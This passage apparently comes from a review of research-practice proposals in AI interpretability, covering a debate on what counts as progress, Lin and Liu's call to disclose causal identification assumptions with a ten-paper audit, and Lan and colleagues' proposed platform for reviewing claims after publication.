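Gao and Google DeepMind agree that researchers need curiosity and regular feedback, and neither wants the whole field to follow one approach. They disagree about what counts as progress. Suppose a network performs worse when explanations replace its activations, and a new method halves that loss. Gao would count that as a step towards full understanding, but Google DeepMind would want to see a benefit on some other task, because nobody knows how small the loss must be before an explanation becomes useful.

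They also disagree about which models to study and how completely to understand them. Google DeepMind advises against exploring freely in tiny language models, because researchers may study quirks that don't carry over to modern ones. Gao wants to understand GPT-1, a small model from 2018, because that could teach researchers how to understand GPT-2. Google DeepMind thinks complete understanding is unnecessary for safety, while Gao considers it worth a large bet even though it might be impossible. One commenter on Gao's post thought it probably was impossible, because an AI model contains far more detail than any person could hold in mind.

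Experiments need controls under either position, but Google DeepMind has the stronger argument about feedback so far, because its team spent the first half of 2024 trying to improve autoencoder scores and learned little about what autoencoders were good for. However, those scores mostly measured how well an autoencoder rebuilt the activations. Gao's tests are harder to pass because they also require the explanations to be right.

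### Disclosing the assumptions behind causal claims

Interpretability researchers often claim that part of a network causes some behaviour, and experiments can seem to confirm such claims without doing so. In 2024, for example, Makelov and colleagues changed what seemed to be the right direction in a network's activations and saw the expected change in behaviour. Changing a perpendicular direction had the same effect, so the first result could not show that the first direction was the one the network normally used.

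Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, recount this case and propose that authors state the assumptions behind such claims. They borrow the idea of an "identification assumption" from economics, where it means a condition that must hold before data can support a causal conclusion. When researchers copy activations from one run into another, for instance, they assume that this doesn't activate a pathway that is normally dormant. Under the proposal, authors would have to:

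- say in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim;
- name the strategy that supports the claim;
- list the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each;
- test each core assumption, estimate what would change if it were false, or say what finding would count against it;
- discuss how the conclusions would change if key assumptions failed.

Authors could leave their assumptions unproven and disagree about theories of causation, as long as readers could see what was unsettled. The proposal would mainly catch overclaiming, especially where authors treat a high score as proof of a cause.

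To show that the problem exists, Lin and Liu audited ten interpretability papers, including *Towards Monosemanticity*. One person coded all ten:

| Question about each paper | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the authors state their identification assumptions in a dedicated section? | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Do they include a test that could show an assumption to be false? | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Do they treat a score as support for a causal claim without separating the two? | 5 | 3 | 2 |

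Both papers in the bottom right cell were mainly critiques of existing methods. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, so we can't infer from the counts how common these omissions are in the field. Nobody had written the section, but that is unsurprising because the field has never asked for one. The seven papers that include no test of their assumptions are better evidence of a problem.

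A larger audit of thirty papers also found no dedicated section, but its two coders read only the abstracts and basic details such as title and year, so they could hardly have found a section in the main text. They agreed on how well authors had disclosed their assumptions in only 57% of cases. Their agreement score was 0.26, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Lin and Liu counted either 19 or 26 papers that treated a score as causal support, depending on how they resolved the coders' disagreements.

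Authors also can't disclose assumptions they haven't thought of. Lin and Liu complain that the 2022 study of how a model picks the right name never dealt with the problem of dormant pathways, but Makelov and colleagues raised that problem only after the study was published. Having to list their assumptions might have led the researchers to notice the problem, but they might also have missed it.

Lin and Liu recognise that the section could become boilerplate, and want reviewers to distinguish serious assumptions from perfunctory ones. That would add work for reviewers on every paper that makes a causal claim. Authors could also avoid the requirement by describing their results in non-causal terms. This would be an improvement if they meant only the weaker claim, but readers may still infer the causal one.

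### Reviewing claims after publication

In June 2026, Lan and colleagues proposed a public platform where researchers would keep reviewing claims after publication. It would host replications, failures, partial results and small corrections that would not fill a paper. Users would also debate guidelines and revise them as the field learned more, as people do with Wikipedia articles.

The platform would record what each claim depends on, down to a particular graph in a paper. If somebody refuted an assumption, the platform would warn people following the claims that relied on it. This could limit the damage from the one-sided citation that Greenberg found in medicine, because readers could see contrary evidence even if a paper left it out.

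Some of this reviewing already happens, but the results are hard to find. In a forum comment, one researcher described retesting the 2022 name circuit with a stricter method and recovering only a fraction of the original effect. In a discussion on the social network X about Heap and colleagues' random-network paper, Sam Marks replied that "this experiment has been done at least 3 times". A searchable record might have saved somebody from repeating it.

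Lan and colleagues illustrate a careful audit with an invented medical case. In it, researchers claim to have found the parts of a model that recognise descriptions of heart attacks. The auditors repeat the main experiments on new prompts and get similar results. But the researchers measured success only by the probability of the answer "urgent". When the auditors instead compare the scores for "urgent" and "not urgent", several of the supposedly important parts have little effect.

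Suppose, for example, that a model gives "urgent" a weight of 1, "not urgent" a weight of 1 and all other answers a combined weight of 2. The probability of "urgent" is 1/4, or 25%. If an intervention reduces the weight of the other answers to 0.5, that probability rises to 1/2.5, or 40%, even though "urgent" and "not urgent" are still equally likely.

Authors could release unfinished work and let others improve it, because correction continues after publication. Lan and colleagues say the guidelines should be minimal and easy to change, in reply to people who think the field is too young for standards. They add that an overgrown literature would be harder to organise later.

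A more serious objection is that reviewing takes work and brings little reward. Suppose a check takes three days and would save ten groups one day each. If one of them does the check, the field gains seven days but that group loses two, so each group is better off if another does it. Lan and colleagues suggest public reviewer profiles, like those on the programming site Stack Overflow, and formal credit for small contributions. These would help only if employers and funders valued them, and the platform had no users when they proposed it.

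### Who pays for the checks, and when

The proposals assign the work of checking to different people at different times:

| Proposal | Who does most of the checking | When |
|---|---|---|
| Standards that rise by stage | The researcher | After exploration and before publication |
| Tests on outside tasks | The research team | Throughout a project, or after about two weeks of exploration |
| Disclosure of assumptions | The authors, then the reviewers | Before publication |
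| Continuous public review | Volunteers | At any time after publication |

Researchers can check their own work soonest and with the least effort, because they have the code and know what they left out, but they also have the most to lose if the result is wrong. Volunteers are more independent, but may check a claim only after other people have spent months on it. Testing on outside tasks reduces the conflict of interest without a long delay, since anyone can rerun a comparison between a new detector and a linear probe. This works best when the team chooses the task before seeing the results.

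None of these arrangements works well for an exploratory note that suddenly becomes popular. Its author may have moved on without claiming to have tested the idea, and volunteers may not notice the note in time. The first group to build on the note has a strong reason to test the idea, because its own work is at risk.

Disclosing assumptions takes authors some time but makes everyone else's checks quicker. Suppose ten papers list the assumption that their interventions don't activate dormant pathways. If somebody shows that a common kind of intervention does activate them, a platform that records assumptions could flag all ten papers at once. Without those lists, a volunteer would have to read the papers closely to find which ones relied on the assumption.
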